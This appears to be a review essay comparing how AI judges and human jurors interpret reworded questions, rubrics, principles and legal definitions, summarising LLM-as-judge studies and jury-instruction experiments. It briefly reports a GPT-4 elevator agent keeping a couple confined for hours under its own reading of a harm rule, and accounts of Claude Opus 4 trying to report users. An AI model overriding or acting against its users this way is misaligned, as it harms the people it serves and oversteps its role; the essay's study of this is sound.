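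*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reviews experiments that found a similar effect when people choose between two options. Negative features counted for more when people had to reject one option than when they had to choose one. This matters for preference labels because "Which response is better?" and "Which response is worse?" should produce the same label. An evaluator who looks for merits under the first question and faults under the second might pick the same response both times, if it is both more useful and more flawed than the other.

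Language models respond to positive and negative wording in much the same way as people. Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, rewrote 1,000 real sentences in a more positive or negative light and collected ratings of their sentiment from people and eleven models. The models' responses correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher, and positive rewriting affected both more than negative rewriting did. But a rewritten sentence may express a different sentiment, so a changed rating is not necessarily a mistake.

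Neither positive nor negative wording consistently brings out worse behavior. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight models for social bias. On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the measured bias was on average twice as large for negative questions as for positive ones. On a set of requests that invited stereotyped answers, all eight models gave more harmful responses to the positive versions.

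### AI judges asked opposite questions

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI judges pairs of opposite questions. The judges assessed whether 1,000 answers were truthful, 1,000 texts were toxic and 1,000 sentences were grammatical. They also assessed whether 300 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, gave usable help toward a prohibited goal. For toxicity, the questions were "is the following TEXT toxic?" and "is the following TEXT non-toxic?" A judge contradicted itself if it gave the same answer to both.

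Every judge did so at least some of the time. The average rate across the four tasks was 5.7 percent for GPT-5-mini, 5.8 percent for GPT-5, and between 7 and 8 percent for the best open models. It was 60 percent for Qwen 2.5 3B and 66 percent for LLaMA 3.2 1B, two of the smallest models.

A judge that answered at random would contradict itself half the time, so rates well above 50 percent can't be noise. LLaMA 3.2 1B contradicted itself on 92 percent of sentences, giving the same answer to "grammatically correct?" and "grammatically incorrect?". Larger models usually did better, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71 percent of the toxicity items, compared with 6 percent for the 7B version.

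The researchers tested only one judge, GPT-5-mini, for noise by running each question three times. Its answers disagreed in 0.8 percent of cases, so noise explains little of its 5.7 percent. The other 13 judges have no such baseline, so noise may explain part of the 7 or 8 percent for the better open models, even at temperature zero.

Hwang and colleagues also measured whether each judge leaned toward "yes" or "no". They took the share of "yes" answers across both forms of the question and subtracted 50 percent, which is equivalent to

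leaning = (yes to both − no to both) / 2

The table combines this with the contradiction rates to show how often each kind of contradiction occurred for six judges. It counts every item equally, so its totals differ slightly from the averages above.

| AI judge | Contradicted itself | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
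| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6.2% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 8.4% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63.4% | 31.5% | 31.9% |

All four OpenAI models leaned toward "no" and the three larger LLaMA models toward "yes", while the Qwen models were divided. LLaMA 3.2 1B's leaning is too small to mean anything, although Hwang and colleagues count it as part of the LLaMA pattern. This model also gave contradictory answers more often than any other judge, so a leaning near zero is not evidence of consistency.

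A judge that leans toward "no" is lenient when the question is "Is this toxic?" and strict when it is "Is this non-toxic?" A judge that leans toward "yes" does the opposite. Someone who switches from GPT-5 to LLaMA 3.3 and keeps the same question may therefore get a stricter toxicity filter. Hwang and colleagues report consistency but not accuracy, so their results don't show which form of the question gives better verdicts.

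Some of the contradictions may reflect a real difference in meaning. In the jailbreak task, the questions were whether the response "provided" concrete guidance and whether it "avoided" doing so. A response with one half-useful hint arguably does neither. This task also had the most contradictions on average, and GPT-5's written reasons suggest that many of them were borderline cases. For example, GPT-5 judged that a response describing a fake charity did not provide guidance for theft, because the response was too vague, but also did not avoid guidance, because it named a specific tactic. Like Rugg's undecided respondents, GPT-5 said "yes" to either question only when the case was clear.

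### What a "yes" consists of

The judges' instructions always listed "Yes" before "No". A judge that leans toward "yes" might prefer the word itself, the option listed first, or affirming what it is asked about. A simple test with reversed questions can't separate these three preferences.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) describes an experiment that can. Ten recent models, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, gave opinions on 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Huang asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, varied which answer came first, and in some versions replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment included 1.35 million trials, but the main results come from only 18 dilemmas.

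Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses the action when endorsing it takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull toward "yes" = p₊ − p₋

If a model endorses the action 90 percent of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes" and 50 percent of the time when it means answering "no", then on scales from −1 to 1, its stance is 0.4 in favor and its pull toward "yes" is also 0.4.

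Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull in the conventional test, −0.91, meaning it strongly favored "no". With "no" listed first, the pull was −0.49. The average of the two, −0.70, is the effect of the words themselves. The model also favored whichever answer came last, and the size of that effect is half the difference between the two pulls, 0.21.

Claude apparently said "no" to both questions because of the word "yes" and the order of the answers, not because it was reluctant to endorse the action. Being undecided could also explain both answers, since it is coherent to neither approve nor oppose something. But in that case Claude should also have favored the negative verdict when the answers had neutral labels, and its preference there was close to zero.

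GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had nearly the opposite result. Without reasoning, its pull in the conventional test was only −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. With neutral labels, it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42, the largest preference for that verdict in any configuration. The preference also appeared with other sets of labels and at every level of reasoning. Huang concludes that the models that pass a test with reversed questions are exactly those whose largest bias the test cannot detect.

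This criticism of the simple test is too harsh. In a yes/no question, "yes" is both a word and the affirmative verdict, so the test measures their combined effect. If Luna is biased toward affirming and equally biased against the word "yes", the two biases cancel and its yes/no answers are balanced on average. The test is misleading only if someone concludes that the model has no bias at all, or that it will stay balanced with other labels, as when a developer tests a judge with yes/no questions and then deploys it with A and B.

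The choice of cases is a more serious weakness because, as with jurors' thresholds, a wording effect hardly shows in clear cases. Huang models the probability of endorsing the action as

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s), p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's stance, which Huang measured separately with rating scales. The size of the wording effect is m, and s is small for a model that switches abruptly between endorsing and rejecting. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.3. The two probabilities are then 66 and 34 percent if the model is undecided (θ = 0), and 98 and 91 percent if it is strongly in favor (θ = 0.9).

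A near-zero result can therefore mean different things. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet the words had almost no effect on its answers, which is good evidence that it is robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and according to the formula, its small overall effect comes from two sizable biases in opposite directions. An audit of an AI judge should include many borderline cases.

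Reasoning reduced the largest biases but didn't remove all of them. Substantial reasoning brought Sonnet 4.5's pull 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22, though its result in the conventional test barely changed. Requesting a little reasoning often had no effect because the models didn't do any. For example, Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99 percent of trials at the low setting.

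Huang's most practical finding is that researchers can avoid a fixed answer format by letting models state their decisions in their own words and having another model classify them. In the study, 97.5 percent of responses were clear enough for AI judges from two companies to classify, and the two judges never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. The classified decisions had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the stances from the rating scales. But the models were deciding moral dilemmas rather than applying written criteria, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for grading.

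### Positively worded principles

The studies so far reversed a question. Developers who write principles for an AI judge make a slightly different choice, between telling it what to look for and telling it what to avoid. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 principles from AI research, public consultations and psychology, and put them all in the form "Choose the response that ...". Llama-3-8B, a small model, used each principle to choose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations. The researchers then checked whether its choices matched people's preferences.

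It did so 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Positive principles did better than negative ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. The researchers say this means positive principles were 27 percent more likely to match human preferences, but the 27 percent applies to the odds, not the probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If negative principles matched people's choices 54.9 percent of the time, their odds would be 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 would give odds of 1.55 for positive principles, or a probability of 60.7 percent. The difference would be about 6 percentage points, whereas a 27 percent increase in probability would be a rise from 54.9 to nearly 70 percent.

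Six points is still a large difference for a judge that beats guessing by only 8, but wording may not be the cause. Kyrychenko and colleagues compared the positive and negative principles already in the collection, which differed in content, unlike their example pair of "most reliable" and "least unreliable", which do seem equivalent. Principles about caution with medical advice and avoiding financial advice were among those that matched people's choices least often, at 51.3 percent each. A rule against financial advice gives no reason to prefer either of two recipes, so the judge can only guess. The principles that matched most often, at about 62 percent, were about care for others, which is relevant to many more conversations.

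The effect might also be specific to the judge. Small models had the most difficulty with negatives in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, and Llama-3-8B may have been bad at finding the "least" of something. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers would have had to write each principle both ways, have several judges apply both versions, and measure a repeat baseline.

Training seemed to reverse the result. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained one model on preferences produced with 58 of Anthropic's principles and another on preferences produced with 15 of those. Llama-3-8B then compared each model's responses to 300 prompts with the original model's, once under each principle. Eight of the ten principles on which the 58-principle model did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive. It won 63 percent of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62 percent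 on caution with medical advice, but only 26 percent on a positive principle about friendliness.

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. A simpler explanation is the training data, which all came from conversations about harmful requests. A model that learns to be more cautious from these conversations will probably become less aggressive and less friendly, however the principles are phrased. The principle with the lowest win rate, 23 percent, was a negative one about ethical sensitivity, and four of the eight negative principles near the top were variations on cultural sensitivity.

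The two results are compatible because the first measures how well a principle predicts people's choices, and the second measures how much a model improved at following it after training. For example, a principle against giving medical advice could be nearly useless for predicting which response people prefer but easy for a model to learn. Neither result shows that a developer should rewrite a negative principle as a positive one.

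### Scores, labels and the order of a rubric

Many AI judges give scores instead of yes/no answers, so their rubrics can also vary in how they order and label the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested rubrics that describe what deserves each score from 1 to 5. They kept the descriptions the same but listed them from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows how many scores changed on the largest of their four test sets (2,780 responses).

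| AI judge | Listed 5 to 1 | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral Small | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Random variation may contribute to these high rates, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the judges' scores change when the same prompt is repeated. The judges also wrote feedback before each score, which gives small random differences more opportunity to affect the result. In JudgeSense, one DeepSeek model was so inconsistent on exact repeats that the same amount of noise here would account for most of the rates in the table.

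The differences within each row are more informative. If noise affects every version about equally, it can't account for much more than the lowest figure in the row. For Qwen3-8B that is 30.5 percent, so reversing the order probably changed at least another 15 percent of its scores. For GPT-4o, the same reasoning gives about 7 percent. Most changes were small. When reversing the order changed GPT-4o's score, the average change was 1.2 points. But even a one-point change matters to a developer who keeps only responses that score 4 or more.

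Changing the form didn't consistently make scores worse. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's rose from 0.567 to 0.584 when the rubric was listed from 5 to 1. Li and colleagues therefore recommend unconventional formats such as descending order or letter grades, but warn that random order reduces accuracy. In their own results, however, GPT-4o's correlation was highest, at 0.595, with the rubric in random order. These differences are small and irregular, so they are a weak basis for recommending any format.

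Showing the judge an example answer had a larger effect. An example that deserved full marks changed 46 percent of GPT-4o's scores and brought the scores closer to people's. But this isn't an equivalent rewording, because the example gives the judge more information about what a good answer looks like. An example with a lower score was riskier, because DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give other responses the same score as the example, whatever their quality.

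## General terms and the meaning an evaluator supplies

Changing a criterion's polarity or format does not change its key words, which are often very general. A principle against harm leaves open whether hurt feelings or a damaged reputation count. In a jury instruction, "insane" and "reasonable" are nearly as open to interpretation. Evaluators must decide for themselves what such words mean, and they may keep using their own meanings after a drafter has changed the official definition.

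He and colleagues asked GPT-4 to operate an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside. Its replies acknowledged that imprisonment is also a harm, but treated infection as the worse one. According to the paper's main text, GPT-4 eventually released the couple, but in the printed dialogue they are still inside after sixteen hours, and one of them is crying. The law's wording allows GPT-4's reading, but it also allows the opposite one, that imprisonment is the worse harm.

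Even with a precise definition, courts still have to decide whether a particular case fits it, as Reisberg points out in *Defining Legal Concepts*, and the judge's and jurors' own understanding of the terms shapes that decision.

### What people think a burglary is

Smith (1993), in *When Prior Knowledge and Law Collide*, describes a 1991 study in which people listed the features of several crimes. They typically described robbery as an armed person taking money or valuables from a home. In law, robbery means taking property from someone by force or the threat of force. It need not involve a weapon or happen in a home, but the victim must be present. Smith also wrote short stories that all met the legal definition of a crime but varied in how closely they matched the popular picture of it. People voted guilty more often when the match was close, whether or not they had heard the judge's instructions.

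In the first of the 1993 experiments, 85 psychology students heard taped instructions and decided twelve short cases. Illinois law defines burglary as knowingly entering a building without authority and with intent to commit a felony there. Six of the defendants were guilty under this definition. Four were typical burglars, such as Hal, who picked the lock on the home of a family on vacation and left with their stereo and jewelry. The other two were unusual. One, Art, was a fired deliveryman who climbed through a warehouse window and lit a fire that burned itself out. The remaining six had committed thefts or robberies without breaking in anywhere. The table shows the share of guilty votes.

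| What students heard | Typical burglaries | Unusual burglaries | Thefts and robberies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "burglary" only | 99% | 22% | 77% |
| The name and the definition | 100% | 39% | 11% |
| The definition only; students guessed the name first | 99% | 69% | 10% |
| The definition only; students guessed the name afterwards | 100% | 65% | 15% |

The definition reduced wrong convictions from 77 to 11 percent. In the unusual burglaries, correct convictions rose only from 22 to 39 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups compared had only 25 and 19 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain. Still, even after hearing the definition, students voted mostly to acquit in the unusual cases, although the defendants were guilty under it.

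The difficulty did not come from the facts of these cases. Smith asked 20 other students whether each defendant had knowingly entered a building, had done so without authority, and had intended to commit a felony. They answered "yes" to all three questions 88 percent of the time for the unusual burglaries and 93 percent for the typical ones.

Smith suggests that the students who heard the definition may have learned only part of it, such as the need for unlawful entry. That would explain why they acquitted the thieves, but not why they acquitted Art, who did enter unlawfully. Perhaps they added the definition to their own idea of burglary instead of replacing that idea, and convicted only when a case fit both.

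Leaving out the word "burglary" seemed to help, although the improvement over giving both name and definition narrowly missed statistical significance. Nearly half of the students who didn't hear the name guessed that the crime was "breaking and entering". Those students convicted in 82 percent of the unusual cases, compared with 60 percent for students who guessed something else. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from students picturing a different familiar crime that happened to fit the law better.

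After a second experiment, on kidnapping, Smith concluded that withholding a crime's name does not stop people from using their prior beliefs about it. In a third, telling people to disregard those beliefs didn't work either. In the fourth, an instruction that corrected people's mistaken ideas about the crime made their decisions more accurate.

Such corrections may be harder to write than this suggests, because people can have several pictures of the same crime. In *The psychology of telling murder stories* (2002), researchers asked 76 people eligible to serve on death penalty juries to imagine a first-degree murder. Their stories followed at least three common patterns, so correcting one picture could leave the others in place.

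### Insanity under different definitions

A much larger experiment tested whether a new legal definition changes verdicts. Rita Simon reported it in her 1967 book *The Jury and the Defense of Insanity*, which Barton (1968) reviewed. Almost 1,200 people from jury pools in Chicago, St. Louis and New York formed 98 juries. They listened to a re-enacted trial, recorded their individual views, then deliberated, often for hours.

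Each jury heard one of three instructions. Under the traditional M'Naghten rule, responsibility depends on whether the defendant could tell right from wrong. The newer Durham rule removes responsibility for acts that "stem from and are the product of mental disease or defect". The third instruction was to acquit if the defendant was insane at the time of the act, with no definition of "insane".

One trial concerned a housebreaker who behaved irrationally in many areas of life. The other concerned a respected fireman who had committed incest with two daughters over several years but otherwise seemed normal. The table shows how many jurors favored a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity before deliberating, and how many juries returned that verdict in the incest case.

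| Instruction | Jurors, housebreaking | Jurors, incest | Juries, incest |
|---|---|---|---|
| M'Naghten | 59% | 24% | 0 of 20 |
| Durham | 65% | 36% | 5 of 26 |
| "Insane" left undefined | 76% | 34% | 4 of 22 |

The 12-point difference between the two rules in the incest case is about as large as the effect of Wisconsin's truth sentences, though Barton calls the effect of the Durham rule small. With roughly 240 and 310 jurors in the two groups, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The juries' verdicts are weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 0 of 20 and 5 of 26 about 6 percent of the time.

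The difference is still much smaller than it would be if jurors had applied the two rules literally. All the psychiatrists in the incest case testified that the fireman could tell right from wrong, so almost nobody should have favored an insanity verdict under M'Naghten, but 24 percent did. The psychiatrists also described him as a long-standing "psychoneurotic", which might have satisfied the Durham rule, but 64 percent of the jurors who heard that rule did not favor the verdict. Barton doubts that these jurors were defying the rule, because many argued that a neurosis like the fireman's was not a "mental disease". The Durham rule had replaced one general term with another, and jurors still had to decide what it meant.

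Their discussions suggest where this meaning came from. Two-thirds of the juries given the M'Naghten rule talked about telling right from wrong, but so did half of the others, whose instructions didn't mention it. Jurors generally excused a defendant who was irrational in many areas of life and held a defendant responsible if he seemed rational apart from the crime. Barton suggests telling jurors explicitly that a defendant can be insane and still know right from wrong, which is the kind of correction that worked in Smith's fourth experiment.

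Jurors also brought their own beliefs about what would happen after the verdict. The judge told half the juries in the housebreaking case that an insanity verdict would send the defendant to a mental institution. The instruction had little effect, because more than 90 percent of jurors assumed it anyway.

*Insanity Defense* (Finkel, 1991) reports that empirical studies had found no significant differences among insanity tests, so Finkel varied the verdicts that mock jurors could choose from instead of the definition. However, these findings don't show that the definitions had no effect. A study would need about 225 people for each definition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as Simon's 12 points.

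Judges have also doubted that rewording the insanity test would change many verdicts. In *United States v. Brawner*, a federal appeals court replaced the Durham rule with a test written by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars. The majority did not expect this to affect "a significant number of verdicts" (quoted in Allen's *The Brawner Rule*), and Judge Bazelon feared that the change was "primarily one of form rather than of substance". If they were right, the two tests meant nearly the same thing, and jurors who gave the same verdicts under both were applying them correctly. That reasoning doesn't apply to M'Naghten and Durham, which differ in meaning on the point that mattered in the fireman's case.

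### How much AI judges disagree about a rule

He and colleagues studied how AI judges interpret general terms, using 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They turned each principle into a rule for a single response. For example, a principle to choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of ..." became a requirement to support and encourage these values. Five open models from three companies then judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

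The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, which is zero when all judges give the same answer and rises as they divide more evenly. If P(y) is the share of judges who give answer y, then

entropy = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

The sum covers every possible answer, here "yes" and "no". With five judges, a unanimous verdict has an entropy of 0, a 4–1 split 0.72, and a 3–2 split 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The disagreement is milder than this suggests, because a conversation counts as disputed even if only one model gives a different answer. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13 percent of the time, about half of the conversations would be disputed.

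The models disagreed much more on some rules. When applying the rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment, they disagreed in 94 percent of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. These figures imply that more than half of the disputed conversations had a 3–2 split.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from the conversion. An AI judge comparing two responses can usually say which shows more respect for equality, or treat them as tied. But a judge asked whether instructions for fixing a spreadsheet "clearly recognize" a right to equality would answer no if it read the criterion literally, and yes if it read it as a ban on violating that right. With the original principle, the judge did not have to choose between these readings.

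He and colleagues also tested which reading the models adopt by default. They had each model apply every rule once narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of its words, and once broadly, by its likely purpose. Where the two readings gave opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the verdict the model gave without guidance on how to read the rule. All five models leaned toward the broad reading on average, but not for every rule. For instance, most leaned toward the narrow reading of a rule about avoiding harm or offense to non-Western cultural traditions.

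### Telling the judge how to read

Lawyers have conventions for interpreting general language, and He and colleagues turned twelve of them into instructions for AI judges. One instruction is to give general terms their general meaning, and another is to assume that every word adds something. The researchers tried all twelve on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. The table shows the average entropy without guidance and the range across the twelve instructions.

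| Rule (shortened) | No guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

Guidance nearly always reduced disagreement, but no instruction was best for every rule. The broad reading gave the lowest entropy for the rule about assumptions and one of the highest for the rule about human control.

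It is less clear that the models agreed more because they followed the guidance. One instruction was to give a repeated term the same meaning throughout. This instruction lowered the entropy for the rule about assumptions from 0.59 to 0.48, even though that rule is a single sentence with no repeated term. Only the prompts with guidance included a warning that many rules are ambiguous, so some of the improvement may come from that warning or from the longer prompt. A control with irrelevant guidance would have separated these explanations.

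Guidance can also create disagreement where there was none. He and colleagues subtracted the average rise in entropy on previously agreed conversations from the average fall on disputed ones. For the rule about humanity's benefit, the result was negative for eleven of the twelve instructions, although all twelve lowered the rule's overall entropy. This measure exaggerates the harm because it gives the two averages equal weight, when only about 14 percent of conversations were previously agreed.

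The researchers also tried to find ambiguous rules with only one model, by having Qwen2.5-32B, one of the five judges, read each rule in several ways. This identified different problem rules than comparing the five models did. The equality rule, which divided the five models most, was the most stable for Qwen, with an entropy of no more than 0.03 across different readings. A rule about freedom of thought and religion divided the five models in only 21 percent of conversations but was among the least stable for Qwen. A model's consistency under different reading instructions is therefore weak evidence of whether other models would make the same judgments.

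### The same principles in different hands

Training usually relies on many principles together, which raises the further problem of how to combine them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave a language model pairs of responses, labeled with the one people preferred, and had it propose principles that would explain the choices. They then tested how well a list of 30 such principles predicted other choices.

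The study used three collections of preferences and six models, and applied each list of principles in two main ways. In one, an AI judge read all the principles and chose a response. In the other, a model applied each principle separately, voting for one response or marking the principle as not applicable, and a program counted the votes. The two methods chose the same response only 73.4 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips.

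Conflicts between principles are one reason, and principles that don't apply are another. In one of the 18 combinations of model and collection, a principle applied to only 7 percent of comparisons on average, so each comparison received about two votes from the whole list. When the votes are tied or there are none, the program picks the first response, while an AI judge can fall back on its own preferences. This may be why the judge predicted people's choices slightly better than the program did, at 64.5 percent compared with 60.7. Clifford and colleagues argue that some of the judge's accuracy comes from the judge itself rather than from the principles.

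Different models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they favored the same response 72 percent of the time. (The paper's summary gives 73 percent, which is the figure for a refined set of principles.) One model agreed with itself 81 percent of the time across repeated runs. Measured against this baseline, noise accounts for about 70 percent of the disagreement between models. The remaining gap of 8 points is substantial. By the squared formula used earlier for rewordings, it would arise if two models' probabilities of favoring a response differed by about 29 points on every comparison. The baseline doesn't apply to the 73.4 percent agreement between the two methods, which has none of its own.

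The researchers then refined the principles by discarding weak ones and rewriting doubtful ones, using cases where those principles had succeeded or failed. An unrefined principle might be to prefer "a conclusive and meaningful resolution", while a refined one is to prefer concrete specifics unless the user requests brevity or a simplified format. Agreement between the AI judge and the vote count rose to 78.4 percent, and the difference in their accuracy shrank to about one point.

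But refining the principles barely changed how often two models favored the same response (from 72.2 to 73.0 percent). The models agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied, perhaps because exceptions gave them more to interpret. More specific principles left the AI judge less to add when combining them, but did not lead different models to interpret them the same way.

Models generated the principles to explain existing choices, and even the best method predicted only about two-thirds of those choices. A careful human drafter might write a list that leaves less to the judge, but the results are still a reason not to treat a set of principles as a complete decision procedure.

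### Names that compete with definitions

Smith's students decided differently depending on whether they heard the word "burglary". Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, found a similar effect in models built for sorting tasks such as moderation. A developer gives such a model a case and several options, each with a short name and a written definition, and the model returns a probability for each option. The researchers tested four open models with 322 to 421 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

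On three ordinary classification tasks, a model called LAYA-TD was right 84.9 percent of the time when given both the names and definitions of the classes, and 85.6 percent when given only the names. It could use the definitions, since it scored 79.7 percent when the names were just A and B. But when each definition appeared under the name of a different class, the model followed the names, and its accuracy fell to 13.6 percent.

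A second test put the whole rule in the definition. The options for a customer's request might be "escalate" and "hold", with "escalate" defined as applying when a customer on the Enterprise plan asks for money back. LAYA-TD scored 74.2 percent with names like these and 89.3 percent when the options were called A and B. Telling it to ignore the names raised the score by only 1.4 points. Smith similarly found that jurors did not set aside their own idea of a crime when told to.

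The paper's title overstates the result of this second test. LAYA-TD scored 83.6 percent when the names were swapped, better than with the correct names, so it was mostly following the definitions. A related model fell from 79.1 to 53.0 percent after the same swap. How the names interfered with the definitions varied from model to model.

The fourth model, VON, gave identical answers whatever the options were called, because its software passes on only the definition of each option. The other three models' software writes the name in front of each definition. When Azizi and colleagues removed the names from the input of those three models, the effect disappeared. When they added names to VON's input, its accuracy on the classification tasks with swapped names fell from 85.1 to 22.8 percent. They changed nothing else, so this is unusually good evidence that the names caused the effect.

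Removing names hurts performance when the names are informative. It raised LAYA-TD's score on the second test to 89.1 percent but lowered its score on the classification tasks to 80.7 percent. The results are also limited because the second test used artificial support tickets and the researchers did not test Jev, the commercial model that introduced this format. Neutral names did produce gains of 12 and 15 points in two general language models, but those models are also small, with about seven billion parameters. It remains to be tested whether a frontier model would give more weight to a rubric line's name than to its description.

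### The case for leaving terms general

Drafters often have good reasons to choose general words. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who attributed the difficulty of regulating the future to "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". Drafters can't foresee every case, and they haven't decided what they would want in the cases they can't foresee. A ban on "harm" can cover a new harm that a ban on listed harms would miss. According to He and colleagues, there is also a political reason, since legislators who disagree about details can sometimes all accept a vague text.

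The experiments on people strengthen this case in one respect, because precise definitions achieved less than a drafter would expect. If jurors add their own idea of burglary to the statute, or their own idea of illness to the Durham rule, replacing a general term with a technical definition may not help much. The jurors' own standard of insanity was also fairly coherent, and some people would want a jury to apply it.

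The results for AI judges are less favorable. When two models understand a principle differently, replacing one with the other changes the rule even if the text stays the same. The problem is harder to see with a single judge, because its labels may be quite consistent yet reflect a reading that the developer never chose or wrote down. Ambiguity is especially risky in AI training, He and colleagues argue, because there is no equivalent of appellate review to correct such a reading.

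An evaluator can also read a general term in a way that nobody foresaw. One of Anthropic's principles was to prefer responses that were "less risky for humanity in the long run". He et al. suggest that a model could take this as a reason to act paternalistically toward its user, and mention accounts that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users for seriously immoral conduct. They admit that such behavior is difficult to trace to a principle.

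None of these experiments properly tests the main benefit claimed for general terms. He and colleagues drew their conversations at random from everyday chatbot use, where most responses are probably harmless by any definition. This may be why a rule as general as "be ethical and moral" was among the most stable under Qwen's different readings. A proper test would need cases that the drafters had not anticipated, and a record of what the drafters decided when they saw them. Researchers could then compare how often a general rule and a detailed one led to the same decision.

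Until then, a reasonable compromise is to keep the general term and correct the misreadings that evaluators are known to make. Smith's fourth experiment supports this for jurors. But drafters can only correct misreadings that someone has already found, so this helps little in unforeseen cases, which are the main reason for using general terms.

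## Rewriting criteria and testing the result

Researchers who rewrite jury instructions repeatedly test the text on people like those who will use it, revise it to prevent recurring errors, and test whether the new wording corrects them. Elwork, Sales and Alfini set out the steps of this method for drafting committees in 1982. Their experiment published in 1977 had shown that comprehension alone is a poor measure of success. According to Severance and Loftus, in *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions* (1982), the rewritten negligence instructions were easier to understand than the originals, but Elwork, Sales and Alfini found no evidence that jurors had become better at applying the law to the facts.

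Elwork and colleagues changed the grammar and organization of the instructions as well as the vocabulary. Their word changes included replacing "violated" with "broke" and "occurrence" with "accident". Even changes this small can affect the meaning, because "accident" suggests that the event was unintended and perhaps that nobody was to blame, and a negligence jury has to decide whether anyone was. Severance and Loftus point out that neither Elwork's team nor the Charrows formally checked whether their rewritten instructions were still legally acceptable.

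*Toward Understandable Jury Instructions* (1982) describes a test of complex and simplified instructions on 314 people, who answered short questions about what they had heard. Comprehension was significantly better with the simplified instructions. But the complex ones came from a real trial and the simplified ones from a simulated trial, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap. According to the article, drafting committees would probably not make their language clearer until appellate courts required it.

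### From jurors' questions to a new text

Severance and Loftus chose which instructions to rewrite by reading the questions that juries in Washington State had sent to judges. Several questions were about the meaning of "intent" or "reasonable doubt". One jury wrote, "We are 11-1, one person feels they need a better definition of intent." Jurors who misunderstand an instruction without realizing it have no reason to ask about it, so this method misses their confusion.

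The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 216 students, who watched an hour-long video of a burglary trial. Some heard no instructions, some heard only a general one about jurors' duties, and some also heard the official instructions on reasonable doubt, intent and prior convictions. The instruction on prior convictions says that jurors may use a defendant's criminal record to decide whether to believe the defendant's testimony, but not as evidence of guilt. Everyone then answered multiple-choice questions about the law and judged ten short cases that required applying it.

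Students with the full set of instructions got 29.6 percent of the multiple-choice questions wrong, compared with 35.6 percent for those with none. Both groups got 52 percent of the questions on prior convictions wrong. In the short cases, though, students who had heard the official instruction applied the rule correctly more often, 56 percent of the time compared with 45 percent.

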